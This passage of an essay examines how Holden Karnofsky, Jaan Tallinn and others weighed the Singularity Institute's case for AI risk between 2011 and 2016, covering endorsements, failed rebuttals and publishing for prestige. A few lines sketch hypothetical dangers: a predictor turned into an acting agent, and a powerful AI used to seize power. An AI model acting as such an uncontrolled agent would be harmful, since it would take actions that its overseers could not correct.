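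Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Institute in February 2011. According to Karnofsky's notes, he told them he accepted many of their most controversial views but saw little sign that they were the right people to act on them. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the Institute's ability to carry out its mission. He wanted to see patents, publications or commercial products. The Institute's existing publications were in philosophy, which he considered "of questionable relevance".

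He was looking for evidence of unusual ability, and did not think the mission required patents. He reasoned that people with rare insights into intelligence should be able to turn some of them into achievements outsiders could recognise, such as speech recognition or translation software.

The interviewees replied that they had changed direction several times. Yudkowsky had been designing a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he gave it up after deciding it was the wrong problem. They also worried that publishing useful techniques would help others build dangerous AI sooner. That worry was consistent with their other beliefs, but an organisation with nothing to publish could say the same, so this explanation should not have made an outsider more confident in them. The interviewees conceded Karnofsky's caution was fair for an outsider.

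His preference for products over papers has some merit, because translation software either works or doesn't, whatever customers think of its makers. But it would have been the wrong test of claims about superintelligence, because a team could write excellent translation software and still be completely mistaken about superintelligence.

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky still found the endorsements unimpressive. People had pointed him to Kurzweil and to Peter Thiel, who had given the Institute $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it raised in the year before the interview. Karnofsky had found no public statement in which either man agreed with the Institute's specific views. From their talks, he thought they disagreed with it, since Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions. He suspected they supported it because they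 liked the Summit or ambitious technology. This was a careful reading, because a donor can want an organisation to exist without believing all its claims.

By then he was also relying more on his own objections, including the one about tools and agents. In 2011 he had given his own opinion of the argument very little weight, but after long discussions with supporters he decided that his objections were not just a layman's misunderstandings. He also had ordinary worries about how the organisation was managed. For example, it had lost $118,803 to theft, and its annual budget was about $541,000.

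Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently taken over the Institute, largely accepted Karnofsky's criticism. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained. He listed many improvements, including a strategic plan and closer checks on the bank accounts, and admitted that much of this came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. These management problems have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, which is a good reason to judge the organisation separately from the argument.

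### Tallinn's search for a rebuttal

In the 2011 interview, the Institute's representatives named Tallinn as one of their two most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of their ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor.

Tallinn may have been convinced before he carried out the search, in which case he was testing a belief he already held. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to collect the rest, and spent most of a year reading them. By the time he emailed Yudkowsky, he was persuaded. After a four-hour meeting in a café, he gave the Institute $5,000, the first of more than $600,000 in donations.

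In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), Tallinn described looking for bugs in people's arguments, as he would in a program at work, and giving an argument some probability if he couldn't find any. Unlike Kruel, he thought he could judge the reasoning for himself, so he had less need of journals or famous names.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, later defended this kind of inference in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013). He pointed out that a successful rebuttal would lower a reader's confidence in an argument, so a failed one must raise it at least a little. He attributed about 30% of the strength of the case for AI risk to the argument itself and 70% to its critics' failure to rebut it.

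A failed search for a rebuttal is stronger evidence that an argument is sound if the search would probably have found a rebuttal of an unsound one. Suppose someone gives an argument a 50% chance of being sound and assumes that sound arguments have no good rebuttals. If the search had an 80% chance of finding a rebuttal of an unsound argument, finding none raises the probability that the argument is sound to 83%. If the chance was 20%, the probability rises to only 56%.

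Tallinn's search was probably closer to the weaker case. It lasted a few days and covered one region, and few of the people best placed to criticise the argument had studied it. Armstrong admitted that the most prominent AI researchers had not yet taken "a really good swing at it", which makes his 70% look much too high. His readers added that if failed rebuttals count in favour of an argument, its failure to convince experts must count against it. Armstrong agreed, but could think of only one expert, Hanson, who had studied the argument closely and still rejected it.

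An email exchange from 2011 is direct evidence that the search missed something. That May, Karnofsky discussed the subject with Tallinn, joined on the phone by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In follow-up emails, published with the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky described how researchers might discover a general method for turning data into predictions. A computer using it could surpass people at prediction almost overnight, as computers had done at arithmetic, without rewriting its own code or doing anything except report its results. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered".

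Tallinn replied the next day that someone could connect the predictor to a simple program that repeatedly queried it about what to do and carried out the answers, and that the two together would be as dangerous as any agent. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to seize power, and he doubted that research on friendly goals would help much in that case. His scenario was a serious objection to the Institute's plans, though it did not refute the danger. He raised it while professing to know very little about AI research.

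Even a thorough search for errors in the reasoning could have shown only that the argument was carefully made. It would not have addressed Goertzel's objection, because he accepted the logic but rejected the premises.

The conversation left Karnofsky unconvinced about the Institute. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a 2011 LessWrong post, quotes him as saying that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy (such as how to act on low probabilities) and about how people would use a powerful AI. This fits badly with his earlier complaint about philosophy papers, because if the main disagreements were philosophical, good philosophy was more relevant than a patent.

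### When publication becomes the aim

The Institute's representatives told Karnofsky that Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were taking the group's ideas to academia, "wherever they might fit and be able to get published", to improve its prestige and its engagement with other thinkers. Karnofsky had encouraged this by telling them which achievements would impress him.

A signal usually gets weaker once people aim at it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that, without special effort, an organisation with real insight has a 40% chance of getting a paper into a good journal in a given year, and one without insight has a 10% chance. A published paper is then evidence of insight, with a likelihood ratio of four. If both kinds of organisation hire experienced academics, choose topics that editors like and resubmit rejected papers, their chances might rise to 90% and 60%. The likelihood ratio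 would then fall to 1.5, even if every paper were honest and competent.

In 2012 Muehlhauser announced that the Institute would publish more peer-reviewed work that year than in all its previous years combined. He had a dozen papers in development, with remote collaborators doing most of the work. The Institute had also contracted a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to write a paper explaining its theory of rational decision-making and publish it in one of a few leading journals. The paper would still have to satisfy referees, and Briggs might improve the theory while writing it up. But a reader who did not know about the contract could easily take the paper as a sign that a respected philosopher had become interested independently.

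Publishing for prestige can still do some good, because it puts ideas in front of people who may find mistakes in them. The prestige motive is a reason to give less weight mainly to the Institute's later papers, since Bostrom, Omohundro and Chalmers had finished theirs before the Institute's publishing campaign and none of them was on its staff.

Tallinn used his own reputation in a similar way. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said he attached it to arguments he believed because people needed some kind of brand before they would take an argument seriously, and he gave the philosopher Huw Price as an example. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, described sharing a taxi with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard of the intelligence explosion before, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing,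 least of all someone with such practical experience of software. The two later founded a research centre at Cambridge with Martin Rees.

Tallinn, a successful engineer, had been persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays, and Price, a Cambridge professor, began to take AI risk seriously because of Tallinn, so they were not the two separate witnesses an outsider might take them for. But Price gave his own reasons in the article, and wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

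### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI as one of the issues in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Until about 2012, Karnofsky considered the lack of endorsements from relevant experts the most important fact about the Institute. He assumed that any important subject has a community of experts. If those experts were not endorsing the Institute's arguments, he thought, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. His best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

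In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the risks. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, many of its points were apparently new to people in the field, and Stuart Russell agreed that getting a machine's values right was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher using his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

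He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science. The rise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, also made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. He also thought the Institute had improved.

Some of this evidence did not exist in 2010, including the reception of Bostrom's book and the recent progress in machine learning. But Karnofsky could have tested his guess about hidden counterarguments much earlier by asking researchers for them, as Kruel began to do in 2011. He could also have checked Russell and Norvig's textbook, which would have given him less reason to assume that experts had examined the worry and rejected it.

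The later careers of Tallinn and Karnofsky show how seriously they came to take the danger. Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, hoping to steer AI companies towards safety, but later told Semafor that "Plan A failed" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Karnofsky joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he said things had a roughly 50% chance of going well even if people remained reckless.

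In 2016, Karnofsky said that he had needed new observations to change his mind. He did not think that faulty logic or a wish to avoid low-status company had held him back, and he said he would not necessarily call someone unreasonable for still holding his old view.
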